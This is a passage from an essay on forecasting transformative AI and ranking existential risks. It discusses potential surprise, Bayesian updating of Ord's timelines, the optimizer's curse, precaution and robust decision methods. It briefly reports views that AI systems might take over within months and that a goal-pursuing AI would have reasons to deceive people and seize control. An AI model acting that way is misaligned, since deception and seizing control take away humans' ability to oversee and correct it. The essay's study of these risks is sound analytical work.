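Shackle, the economist who refused to give the catch-all a probability, gave up on probabilities altogether for decisions that are unique and irreversible. In their place he used potential surprise, which Derbyshire defended in 2026 as a foundation for risk analysis. For each outcome, the forecaster asks how surprised she would be if it happened, given how she sees the world now. On a scale from 0 to 10, she gives 0 to an outcome that seems perfectly possible and 10 to one that seems impossible. The AI forecast might look like this:

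| Outcome | Probability | Potential surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by the end of 2030 | 33% | 1 |
| Between 2031 and 2050 | 37% | 0 |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | 3 |
| Something not on this list | 10% | 0 |

The probabilities have to sum to 100%, but the degrees of surprise have no required total. Suppose it occurs to her that experts may never agree on whether transformative AI has arrived. If she gives this a 20% chance, she can take at most 10 points from the last row and has to take the rest from the other rows. On Shackle's scale, she can give it a 2 and leave the other entries alone, unless the new possibility changes her reasons for them. She can also admit that an unlisted outcome wouldn't surprise her at all, and this doesn't make any listed outcome seem less possible.

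The potential surprise of "by 2050" is the smaller of the first two entries, which is 0. For a chain of events, the final outcome is no more surprising than the most surprising step that leads to it. If none of the ten steps in a scenario would surprise her once the earlier ones had happened, the ending wouldn't surprise her either. But the probability of a chain of ten likely steps can still be low, so potential surprise can help her judge whether a story is possible, but not whether a detailed story is unlikely.

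A more basic objection is that potential surprise gives no odds. Neither heads on a fair coin nor a six on a fair die would surprise anyone, although heads is three times as likely. The government considering the $1 billion programme needs to know whether the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 is above 25%, and it can't work that out from a surprise of 1 out of 10.

Shackle's own method for decisions compares options without using odds. For each option, the decision-maker picks the gain and the loss that most grip her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. In Derbyshire's example of a $5,000 investment, the most striking loss is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and the most striking gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. The investor compares this pair with the pairs for her other options. But two investments could have the same pair even if she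 thought one was twice as likely to lose money as the other. Derbyshire can reply that nobody has reliable odds for a unique decision. That is a reason to treat the odds with caution, but it would be strange to ignore them entirely when she has a view about them.

Derbyshire thinks this focus on extremes might have led the British government to impose a strict quarantine as soon as COVID-19 arrived in 2020. The government instead spent about two weeks on modelling, and he cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. The example supports taking the worst case seriously, but it is a weaker argument against using probabilities. The models underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and a decision-maker who assigned a reasonable probability to faster spread could also have acted at once.

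Potential surprise may be more useful for finding possibilities than for weighing them. In a randomised trial that Derbyshire and colleagues published in 2025, people suggested more extreme values when asked for surprising ones than when asked for values that were "extreme, yet still probable". More extreme values aren't necessarily more accurate, but a forecaster who tends to leave things out could first ask what would surprise her, add the answers to her list of possibilities, and only then assign probabilities.

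### Ord's forecast after November 2026

When Wiblin interviewed him in July, Ord kept his median of 2038 and his wide interval. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, but gave several reasons to expect it later:

- AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more abilities it still needs.
- Companies can't go on increasing their spending on chips at the same rate.
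- The recent leaps in mathematics and programming came from training on problems with answers that a computer can check, and most work isn't like that.
- AI had proved theorems but had not invented new branches of mathematics.

By November, many forecasters had moved their dates earlier. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz reported that Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel's earlier median, quoted in Ord's essay, was 2032 for the less demanding milestone of AI that learns on the job as well as a person. The researcher Paul Christiano thought that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months.

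Ord's own figures can be used to calculate how much such evidence should change his forecast. In March he gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and an 80% chance of arriving later or never, or odds of one to four. Suppose the evidence from November was four times as likely if transformative AI arrives within those five years as if it doesn't. The odds would then be even, so the chance of arrival by early 2031 would rise to 50%, and the median would move about seven years earlier. But the probability he put after 2038 would still be about 31%, down from 50%.

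| How strongly the evidence favours arrival within five years | Chance by early 2031 | Chance after 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 20% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 42% |
| 4 to 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 to 1 | 71% | 18% |

Even in the last row, the 80% interval extends beyond 2038, because more than 10% of the probability lies after that year. The new evidence therefore undermines the median of Ord's forecast much more than its breadth.

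The strength of the evidence is disputed. Tadepalli objects that METR measured the automation of AI research and not the step from there to superintelligence, which is a reason to prefer one of the lower ratios. Ord made a related point in July, comparing a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to learn each job. He guessed that it might need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level. METR's data give no reason to expect a shorter delay. But Ord's definition of transformative AI requires only that it could take over the world and is doubling the pace of progress. An AI might meet both conditions long before it could run a large company well, so the delay is a weaker reason to forecast late dates than it first appears.

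The disagreement that Ord started from also persists. Mowshowitz found many remaining sceptics, and in late November Erdil and Kokotajlo were still more than 30 percentage points apart on the probability that AI would surpass human experts before 2029. But the disagreement now centres on earlier dates. Ord argues that people should cover the range of informed opinion, so when that range moves earlier, a forecast based on it should too. Anyone who still cites *Broad Timelines* for a median of 2038 is relying partly on opinions that some experts have since abandoned.

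## Which technological risks should come first

In his book *The Precipice*, published six years before *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord ranked the dangers by his estimate of how likely each was to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential, for instance through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) discussed most of the estimates with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*.

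| Risk | Chance within a hundred years |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in a million |
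| Exploding star | 1 in a billion |

Ord put the total existential risk at about one in six. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) says the "other" row of those estimates covers dystopian societies, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments.

The evidence is weakest for the risks ranked highest. Astronomers believe they have found all four asteroids more than 10 kilometres across that come near the Earth, and have calculated that none will hit it in the next century. For AI, Ord multiplied two judgements: a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity will then lose control of its future. When Koehler asked about this pattern, Ord answered that a longer record gives people more data to confirm that a risk is low. He thought that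 without such a record, uncertainty is usually a reason for more concern.

### Small estimates deserve the largest corrections

One argument for ranking poorly understood technologies highly starts from the chance that a reassuring analysis is wrong:

1. A reported probability of catastrophe holds only if the analysis behind it is sound.
2. Analyses of new technologies are more likely to contain serious flaws, and people have fewer other reasons for confidence if the analysis fails.
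3. When the reported probability is very small, allowing for a flaw almost always raises it.
4. So if two risks have the same very small reported probability, the less understood one should usually come first.

Suppose two reports each put the risk from a technology at one in a million. The formula from Ord and colleagues for flawed arguments then gives very different results:

| | Well-studied technology | New technology |
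|---|---|---|
| Reported risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the analysis is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| Risk if it is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Corrected risk | about 2 in a million | about 1 in 500 |

The risk from the well-studied technology doubles, while the risk from the new one rises about 2,000-fold. Nearly all of the new technology's revised risk comes from multiplying 20% by 1%, so it would still be about 1 in 500 if the report's estimate had been one in a billion.

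The ranking of the two risks is more reliable than the figures. The new technology ranks first as long as its risk, if the analysis is flawed, is above about six in a million. Someone who thinks 1% is far too high can therefore still agree with the ranking.

Allowing for the chance that an analysis is flawed may barely change a risk estimate that is already high. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at 10% but has a 20% chance of being flawed. If the risk would be 12% given a flaw, the corrected estimate is 10.4%. If it would be 5%, the corrected estimate is 9%.

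However, a risk that the correction multiplies by a larger factor doesn't necessarily rank higher. Going from 10% to 10.4% adds 0.4 percentage points, twice as much as the 2,000-fold increase added to the new technology's risk. The correction can reorder the bottom of a list like Ord's, but AI and engineered pandemics were already near the top.

New evidence can still change a large estimate. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI ended 100 years away, implying about a 90% chance that it arrives within a century. If he still put the chance of losing control at 20%, his estimate of the risk from AI would now be about 18%. But the two milestones aren't identical, and he may have revised the 20%.

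### Where a sceptic should start

The corrected risk depends on the risk a forecaster would estimate without the analysis, and a sceptic can argue that this estimate should be close to zero. Koehler put a version of this objection to Ord, suggesting that if the evidence is weak, a cautious forecaster might start with a low estimate and barely move from it. Ord answered that a deliberately sceptical starting point can help a scientific community avoid false alarms, but a person deciding what to believe should start from a realistic one.

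A low starting point can also be realistic. *Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay that disputes Ord's figures for AI and pandemics, points out that people have a very long history of wrongly predicting the end of the world. This history gives only limited reason for doubt, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction, and many of the failed predictions had no scientific mechanism behind them. It is weaker evidence against a warning that describes step by step how a technology could cause the harm than against one that resembles those failed predictions.

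Another reason for caution is that when risks are ranked by uncertain estimates, those at the top are likely to be there partly because of error. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies it to existential risks.

Suppose ten risks each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000. Analysts understand five of them well and estimate them correctly. Their estimate for each of the other five is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one of those five estimates is too high is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A poorly understood risk will therefore almost certainly rank first, with an estimate ten times the true figure, even though the analysts have no general tendency to exaggerate.

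In titotal's model, the top estimate was typically more than 50,000 times too high. That figure depends heavily on how large the errors are, and titotal calls it highly uncertain. It is much easier to establish that the top estimate tends to be too high than to establish by how much.

The correction for flawed analyses raises the report's estimate of one in a million. The curse is a reason to suspect that the forecaster's own guess of 1% is too high, especially if she made similar guesses about a hundred technologies and is now looking at the highest. Before ranking them, she should move her least reliable guesses towards what is typical for technologies of that kind. But nobody has a record of existential catastrophes from which to work out what is typical.

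### A separate entry for unforeseen risks

The case for listing unforeseen risks separately starts with past lists, which lacked dangers that experts now rank among the greatest. By induction, today's lists probably have gaps too. Some of the missing dangers could be as destructive as the listed ones. If so, anyone who omits an entry for unforeseen risks is treating them as impossible.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted existential catastrophes into four groups: sudden extinction, permanent stagnation, an advanced civilisation that achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable, and the gradual loss of what people value. He included "something unforeseen" in all four. He ranked the 11 causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability and placed "something unforeseen" seventh, above asteroids, natural disease and runaway global warming. It came last in the other three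 groups.

Bostrom's entry on physics disasters relies on the same reasoning. He thought the disasters people had proposed, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole, seemed impossible under the best current theories. He worried mainly that physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so there could be more realistic dangers that nobody had found.

Ord put the risk from unforeseen human-caused threats at 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics. When Wiblin asked how anyone could arrive at such a number, Ord said it wasn't lower because people had discovered many of the risks so recently. He thought someone 50 or 100 years ago would have found it very hard to predict today's list of major risks, and the attempts he knew of hadn't done well. He admitted he had less of a case for why the figure wasn't higher, but he thought there was a decent chance that humanity would start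 to reduce risks of every kind within the century.

Even the danger from asteroids is a recent discovery. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and the theory that one killed the dinosaurs dates from 1980. Ord suggested that somebody plot when each risk was discovered, and saw no particular sign that the discoveries were running out.

Asteroids had threatened the Earth all along, however, and humanity's survival so far suggests an upper limit on such natural risks, even unidentified ones. Humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the total natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk, including undiscovered risks, is probably below about 1 in 2,000 per century. Bostrom warns against relying too heavily on past survival, because only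 survivors can look back on it. The limit also doesn't apply to risks from technologies that didn't exist for most of those centuries, which is why Ord's large entry is for human-caused risks.

### Is 1 in 30 too high?

Aird was surprised that Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks was about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war or climate change. He also doubted Ord's statement that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which seemed too precise for such a difficult subject. Dividing the estimate for unforeseen risks by three would still leave it at 1 in 90, 11 times the estimate for nuclear war. If it were 30 times too high, the two risks would be about equal, and it is hard to see what evidence could rule out an error that large.

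The history Ord cites is better evidence that unforeseen risks make up a large share of total existential risk than that they are large in absolute terms. Nuclear weapons probably account for much of the existential risk between 1920 and 2020, and few people in 1920 would have listed them as a risk. A forecaster in 1920 should therefore have assigned a large share of the total to unforeseen risks, but that total may have been small. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000 over the coming century, although it may have been higher during the Cold War.

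Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks assumes that the total risk this century is high, not just that unforeseen risks are a large share of it. Most of his total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, so anyone who thinks he overestimated those two by a factor of 100 should probably lower the estimate for unforeseen risks as well. That estimate isn't independent evidence that the century is dangerous.

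The broad categories have also been fairly stable. Bostrom's 2002 list already contained badly programmed superintelligence, engineered diseases, nuclear war and runaway warming, though he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Mirror life would fit under his entry for genetically engineered biological agents. Wiblin made a similar point to Ord, asking what was left once a list covered computers, the life sciences and physics. But a category can include a danger and still be too broad to help anyone know what to look for. A government that prepared in 2023 for an engineered virus, for example, might have done nothing useful against mirror bacteria.

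Comparing a catch-all with single risks can also mislead. If the 1 in 30 consists of 30 unrelated dangers of equal size, each has a chance of about 1 in 900, close to Ord's figure for nuclear war. The catch-all would then rank second as a group, but no single danger in it would.

### Precaution about new technologies

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, give a different reason to treat poorly understood technologies as more dangerous than a calculation suggests:

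1. People understand the consequences of some choices well, while the consequences of others depend heavily on possibilities nobody has listed.
2. Past experience gives people reason to expect such possibilities even when they can't describe them.
3. Most surprises are unpleasant.
4. An analysis of known risks alone therefore underestimates the cost of the poorly understood choices.
5. If there is a safe alternative, a rule against those choices can offset the error.

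Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve a project that is worth 10 if it has no hidden hazard and −40 if it does. She hasn't thought of the hazard, so approval looks worthwhile to her. A study would cost 1 and would reveal the hazard if there is one. The table shows the average result of each policy, calculated from the true chance of a hazard.

| Policy | 10% chance of a hazard | 30% chance of a hazard |
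|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 5 | −5 |
| Always reject | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve if there is no hazard | 8 | 6 |

Grant and Quiggin's strong version of the precautionary principle rules out any plan open to unpleasant surprises whenever a safe alternative exists. Under this version, the regulator would reject the project, which is better than approving it without a study if the chance of a hazard is above 20%. But the strong version also rules out the study, since she might pay for it and then have to reject the project anyway. Grant and Quiggin find this somewhat perverse. Their modified version allows a plan with a fallback that limits the loss, such as a study followed by the option to reject. They prove that the modified version does better than the strong one if the chance of an unpleasant surprise is below 50%.

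That result depends on the study revealing the hazard. A test of a new chemical might reveal it, but a pre-release test of an AI system might not if the danger appears only after millions of people start using it. A regulator who relies on a weak test has less protection than in the example.

Grant and Quiggin also consider a company that would receive the project's benefits while the public suffers the damage. If the regulator approves projects without studies, the company has no reason to pay for one, because a study could only change the approval to a rejection. If she rejects every project that lacks a study, the company may decide to pay for one. This precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

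The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every course of action has risks, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid everything, including doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin avoid this objection by requiring a safe alternative. That requirement limits their argument, because keeping things as they are isn't safe if the new technology would also protect people. Bostrom thought that superintelligence, though dangerous itself, could shorten the world's exposure to dangerous nanotechnology. He also counted permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so on his definition a world that gave up on new technology would be certain to suffer one.

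### Unknown benefits and unknown harms

The premise that most surprises are unpleasant is open to dispute, and Grant and Quiggin state it as a condition. *Critical review of The Precipice* criticizes Ord for worrying about more people gaining access to biotechnology while leaving out how many of them will use it to prevent disease. Far more research goes into preventing disease than causing it.

Whether surprises do more good than harm depends on their size as well as their number. If nine unpleasant surprises have a value of −1 each and one pleasant surprise has a value of 20, the total is 11. If nine pleasant surprises have a value of 1 each and one disaster has a value of −1,000, the total is −991. The case for precaution is therefore strongest where the worst surprise could be far larger than the best one.

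Extinction may be such a case, since nobody can recover from it, whereas people who delay a useful technology can usually have it later. But the delay may also do permanent harm to people who die in the meantime. Bostrom noted that if the survival of people now alive is a large part of what makes a future desirable, delaying an advanced civilisation until almost all of them were dead could itself count as an existential catastrophe. He left open whether to value their survival that highly.

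A critic might conclude that unknown benefits and harms cancel out, so a ranking should ignore both. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has worked out when this reasoning is sound. In *Cluelessness*, she distinguishes simple from complex sources of ignorance about an act's consequences.

In Greaves's simple cases, the possibilities match exactly. Helping an old lady across the road might eventually lead to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and nobody has any reason to consider one more likely than the other. Greaves argues, against the philosopher James Lenman, that people should give the two equal probability. The expected difference in unknown effects is then zero, so people can decide based on the effects they can foresee, even though the actual unknown effects may be enormous.

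In complex cases, people have reasons to expect effects in both directions but don't know how to weigh them. A new method for designing viruses could help a terrorist, but it could also help scientists make vaccines faster. These possibilities don't match exactly, so there is no reason to think the harm and the benefit are equally likely or equally large. The view that they cancel out is a substantial claim, as is the view that the harms are larger.

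Powerful new technologies are usually complex cases, so the objection that unknown good and bad effects cancel out fails as a general reply to precaution. But we can't assume that unknown effects are mostly bad either. Ranking the risks requires some evidence about whether the unknown effects are likely to be good or bad.

In the interview, Ord accepted a similar condition, that a risk needs some positive reason for concern. Koehler had worried that if uncertainty alone made a risk more serious, people would have too much to worry about, and Wiblin added that everyone would have to work on whatever they knew least about. For AI, Ord pointed out that humans control the Earth's future because of their intelligence, and he cited arguments that an AI pursuing a goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control. He said he would be much less worried without these reasons.

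Requiring a known way for a technology to cause catastrophe makes the precautionary argument narrower and more useful. A new battery and a method for making viruses more contagious could both have effects that nobody has anticipated. Only the virus research has a known way for a mistake to kill millions of people, so it should get higher priority.

### When guesses outweigh measurements

All three arguments can give a guess more influence than a measurement. Suppose a government compares a disease that reliably kills 10,000 people a year with a hypothetical catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive.

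| Guessed chance of the catastrophe per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |

The disease comes first under the lower two guesses and the catastrophe under the highest. Experience can hardly help the government choose between the guesses, because fifty years without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely with an annual chance of one in a million (99.995%) as with one in 100,000 (99.95%).

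*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to policymakers. It points out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much effort on the risk of an alien invasion. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains why collecting more data doesn't easily solve the problem. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend, and even a good trend would describe present AI, whereas people are worried about future systems.

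Ord defends his numbers by arguing that vague words would be worse. A reader who learns only that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether he means one in a million, which might still justify precautions, or one in ten. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on a risk when nobody gives a number, and a government that spends nothing is acting as though the risk's probability, or the chance of reducing it, is very low.

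Both sides are partly right, because a guess can be the best available estimate and still be too weak to settle a close comparison with a measured risk. A forecaster can find the figure at which the ranking would change, such as the six in a million for the new technology. If every reasonable guess is on the same side of that figure, the ranking is reliable even though the probability is uncertain. In the comparison with the disease, the ranking changes at an annual chance of 1 in 800,000. A forecaster whose reasonable guesses run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 should admit that she can't say which risk comes first.

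### Scale, neglect and tractability

The most probable catastrophe isn't always the best one to work on. Besides probability, people who set priorities often consider a problem's scale, how much others neglect it, and its tractability, meaning how much of the problem extra effort would remove. Aird points out that Ord's estimates mainly concern scale.

The next table compares ways to spend $1 billion, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. The assumptions are that each catastrophe would kill all of them and that malaria programmes save one life per $5,000. The figures for the share of each risk removed are invented.

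| Use of $1 billion | Chance of catastrophe | Share removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 800,000 |
| Malaria | | | 200,000 |
| The new technology | 1 in 500 | 1% | 160,000 |
| Unforeseen risks | 1 in 30 | 0.01% | about 27,000 |
| The well-studied technology | 2 in a million | 50% | 8,000 |

Unforeseen risks rank second by probability among the four catastrophes but third by lives saved, because it is hard to reduce a risk that nobody can describe. Spending on them would have to remove about 0.075% of the risk to save as many people as the same money would save from malaria, which is about 200,000. Nobody knows how to tell whether a programme has achieved that reduction, and if it falls short, the money would have saved more people from malaria.

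Counting future generations can move all four catastrophes above malaria, but it doesn't change their order, because it multiplies the value of preventing any extinction by the same factor. Doubt about the size of that factor therefore matters only for the comparison with malaria. According to *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, Bostrom has argued that even on the most conservative assumptions, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives. That implies 10¹⁶ future lives at stake. If only the people alive today count, the same reduction is expected to save 80 lives. According to the blog, estimates as large as Bostrom's are too high by many orders of magnitude.

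A higher estimate of the total risk can also make the future look less valuable. Ord described a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk every century and can reduce it only in the present one. Humanity will last 100 centuries on average if the risk is 1% per century, and two if it is 50%. Eliminating this century's risk prevents a catastrophe that is 50 times as likely in the more dangerous world, but the future it protects is a fiftieth as long, so the benefit is the same. Thorstad (2022) extends the model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* and finds that, under a range of assumptions, pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. However, Ord had already noted in the 2020 interview that high risk makes the work more important if the danger will fall later, because the future beyond this century could then be vast.

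The length of the future affects how much society should spend on existential risks as a group, but not whether AI risk should take priority over asteroid risk, since preventing either catastrophe would protect the same future.

Ord's estimates also take into account the work he expects people to do to reduce the risks. He thought the total risk would be about one in three if humanity mostly kept ignoring the dangers, and lowered it to one in six because he expected a response. His estimate for a particular risk may be modest because he expects people to work on it, so a modest figure doesn't show that further work is unnecessary.

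Neglect is easier to measure than scale, because one can count the researchers and the money. In 2002 Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks. When few people have studied a danger, the first researchers to do so can find large errors with little effort. But some risks, such as alien invasion, are probably neglected for good reason, so neglect raises the value of work on a risk only if there is some evidence that the risk is real and that the work could help.

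Poorly understood risks are usually harder to reduce, but some measures can reduce risks that nobody has identified. Aird suggests better institutional decision-making and research into global priorities. Bostrom thought that peace and international cooperation would help in almost every scenario. These measures would also reduce known risks, so the case for them doesn't depend entirely on unforeseen ones. This overlap also makes it hard to say how much they reduce unforeseen risks in particular.

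Which risk should come first also depends on when work on it would be most useful. In 2020, Ord accepted that work on AI might achieve more once people knew what form the technology would take. He was most worried about systems that act as agents, and less about ones that only answer questions. Companies are now deploying AI agents, so there is less reason to wait.

Poorly understood risks may deserve priority for research even when they don't deserve it for spending on protection. Ord observed that a small amount of new evidence can change large, uncertain estimates the most. Suppose a study of the new technology has a 10% chance of finding that the risk is 1 in 50 and a 90% chance of finding that it is one in a million. The average is still about 1 in 500, as conservation of expected evidence requires. But the lower figure would remove the technology from the list of priorities, and the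 higher one would put it close to engineered pandemics. If the study costs a few million dollars, it makes sense to do it before deciding where to spend the $1 billion.

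## What to do when the forecast may be wrong

Someone who has decided which risk comes first still has to act on a forecast that may be wrong. They can prepare for several dates at once, choose an option that does acceptably in most futures, plan to change course when a particular signal appears, or gather better information before committing. Each of these approaches has drawbacks, and sometimes it would be better to rely on the forecast.

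### Preparing for early and late arrival

In the Forethought essay that argues for wide distributions of dates for transformative AI, Ord describes two mistakes in planning around them. The first is to pick the date one prefers, as a minister may do when he hears that transformative AI could arrive next year or in 25 years. Ord compares him to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider that possible too. The second mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up. Ord expects it to last until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be left.

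He recommends hedging against early arrival, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI comes soon. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. Specialists in AI risk already do a lot of it, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date, though he admits he can't see everything they work on.

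Long projects can make sense even if transformative AI might arrive before they finish. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought human-level AI might come too soon for the book to matter. He estimates that a book takes about five years to go from plan to influence. If transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, even if it would be worthless when AI arrives first.

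Whether to write the book depends on the alternative. Suppose the book would be worth three times as much as a quick project if it had time to have an effect.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Value of the book | Value of the quick project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 71% | 0.9 | 1 |

The lower two rows use Ord's forecast, updated on evidence that favours early arrival by 4 to 1 and by 10 to 1. The book remains the better choice until the chance of early arrival passes 67%. But Ord also notes that far fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, which makes quick work more valuable. If this doubled the value of the quick project, the book would be the better choice only when the chance was below 33%. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

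If transformative AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. Ord notes that by 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may have invaded Taiwan or built a strong chip industry of its own, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Work tailored to today's companies and officials could be useless by then. People who warn of disaster by a particular year may also be ignored once that year has passed without one.

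Hedging between early and late arrival of a technology is worthwhile when the first part of a budget does the most good. The first ten people who plan for early arrival probably achieve more than the next ten, so a funder can divide staff between the two scenarios until one more person would add about the same value to either. Splitting a budget works badly for a project that achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size.

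### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

A robust option does acceptably well across the plausible futures, even if it is best in none of them. Researchers at RAND developed a way to look for such options, called Robust Decision Making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, explain the steps:

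1. The people involved in a decision define their goals, their options and the factors they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts take a proposed plan and run a computer model of it hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures where the plan fails from those where it succeeds.
4. They compare ways to fix the weakness and what each would cost. The group then chooses one or goes back to the first step with a revised plan.

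The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, made a long-range plan in 2005 without considering climate change. It intended to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. RAND later tested the plan in 200 cases, and it failed in 120 of them. The agency defined failure as costing at least 20% more than the best estimate, including the cost of shortages. The plan failed mainly when three conditions, each of which did little harm alone, occurred together: at least 10% less rain fell, at least 3% less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

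The analysts then changed the plan so that the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This cut failures to about 30, even though the agency's first investments stayed the same. The agency also added more recycling and more storage for dry years, which brought the number down to 25.

The analysts chose the cases to cover a wide range of assumptions, some of which may be much less likely than others, so the 120 failures don't mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing. To decide how much to pay for the improvements, the agency still needed some idea of how likely the dry futures were.

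The method can also expose an assumption that nobody has examined. In 2007, Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee that covered insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about compensation. Plans based on AI forecasts could have a similar weakness if they adopt the forecasters' assumption that no government will slow development.

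Robust Decision Making is only as good as its model and its list of uncertain factors. The water agency tested its plan against six factors, so none of the 200 cases showed how the plan would perform if some other factor changed. Analysts also had a reasonable model of how rain becomes drinking water. Nobody has a comparably well-tested model of how a safety programme changes the outcome of transformative AI, so a similar exercise for AI would depend much more on judgement.

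### Choosing between three programmes

Suppose a government can fund only one of three programmes. Programme A is an emergency effort that helps only if transformative AI arrives early. Programme B is a long research programme that helps only if the AI arrives late. Programme C trains people to test AI systems, which helps in either case. The payoffs are invented.

| Programme | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Largest regret | Expected value at 20% chance of early | At 35% | At 60% |
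|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.35 | 4.6 |

Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same future. If AI arrives early, C yields 5 when A would have yielded 10, so C's regret is 5. If AI arrives late, C's regret is 2. C's maximum regret of 5 is the smallest of any option, but C has the highest expected value only if the chance of early arrival is between about 29% and 44%. B has the highest expected value at 20%, and A has the highest at 60%.

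C is most attractive when the people who have to agree hold different forecasts. An official who gives early arrival a 20% chance expects C to be 0.6 worse than B, and A to be 2.8 worse than B. A colleague who gives it a 60% chance expects C to be 1.4 worse than A, and B to be 3.6 worse than A. Both can accept C without agreeing on when the technology will arrive.

If everyone agrees on 60%, C is a mediocre choice, because it gives up almost a quarter of A's expected value to protect the government against a disagreement that doesn't exist. Robust options can also appeal to officials for a bad reason. C, for example, never leads to an obvious disaster that someone could blame on them.

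Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which programme is favoured by the rule of choosing the smallest maximum regret. Suppose someone proposes a fourth programme, D, that pays 18 if AI arrives early and loses 20 if it arrives late. Both officials would reject D, but it raises the best possible payoff for early arrival to 18. C's maximum regret rises to 13 and A's only to 8, so the rule now favours A over C. The rule is therefore better for finding options worth discussing than for making the final choice.

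The government may also be able to split its budget. If payoffs grow in proportion to spending, putting a third of the money into A and two thirds into C yields about 6.7 if AI arrives early and 2.7 if it arrives late. The regret is about 3.3 either way, which is lower than the maximum regret for any single programme.

### Waiting for a signal

The water agency gained most from a promise to check and respond. A trigger makes such a promise definite, because people agree in advance on an observable event that will lead them to change a plan. In their RAND report on forecasting human-level AI, Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI that can complete several-week software projects without help, and AI that automates more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any assumption that transformative AI is far away.

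Sarma and colleagues want different policies to depend on different evidence. Security measures should depend on whether someone has demonstrated a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can mostly wait until job losses or falling wages appear in the data. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

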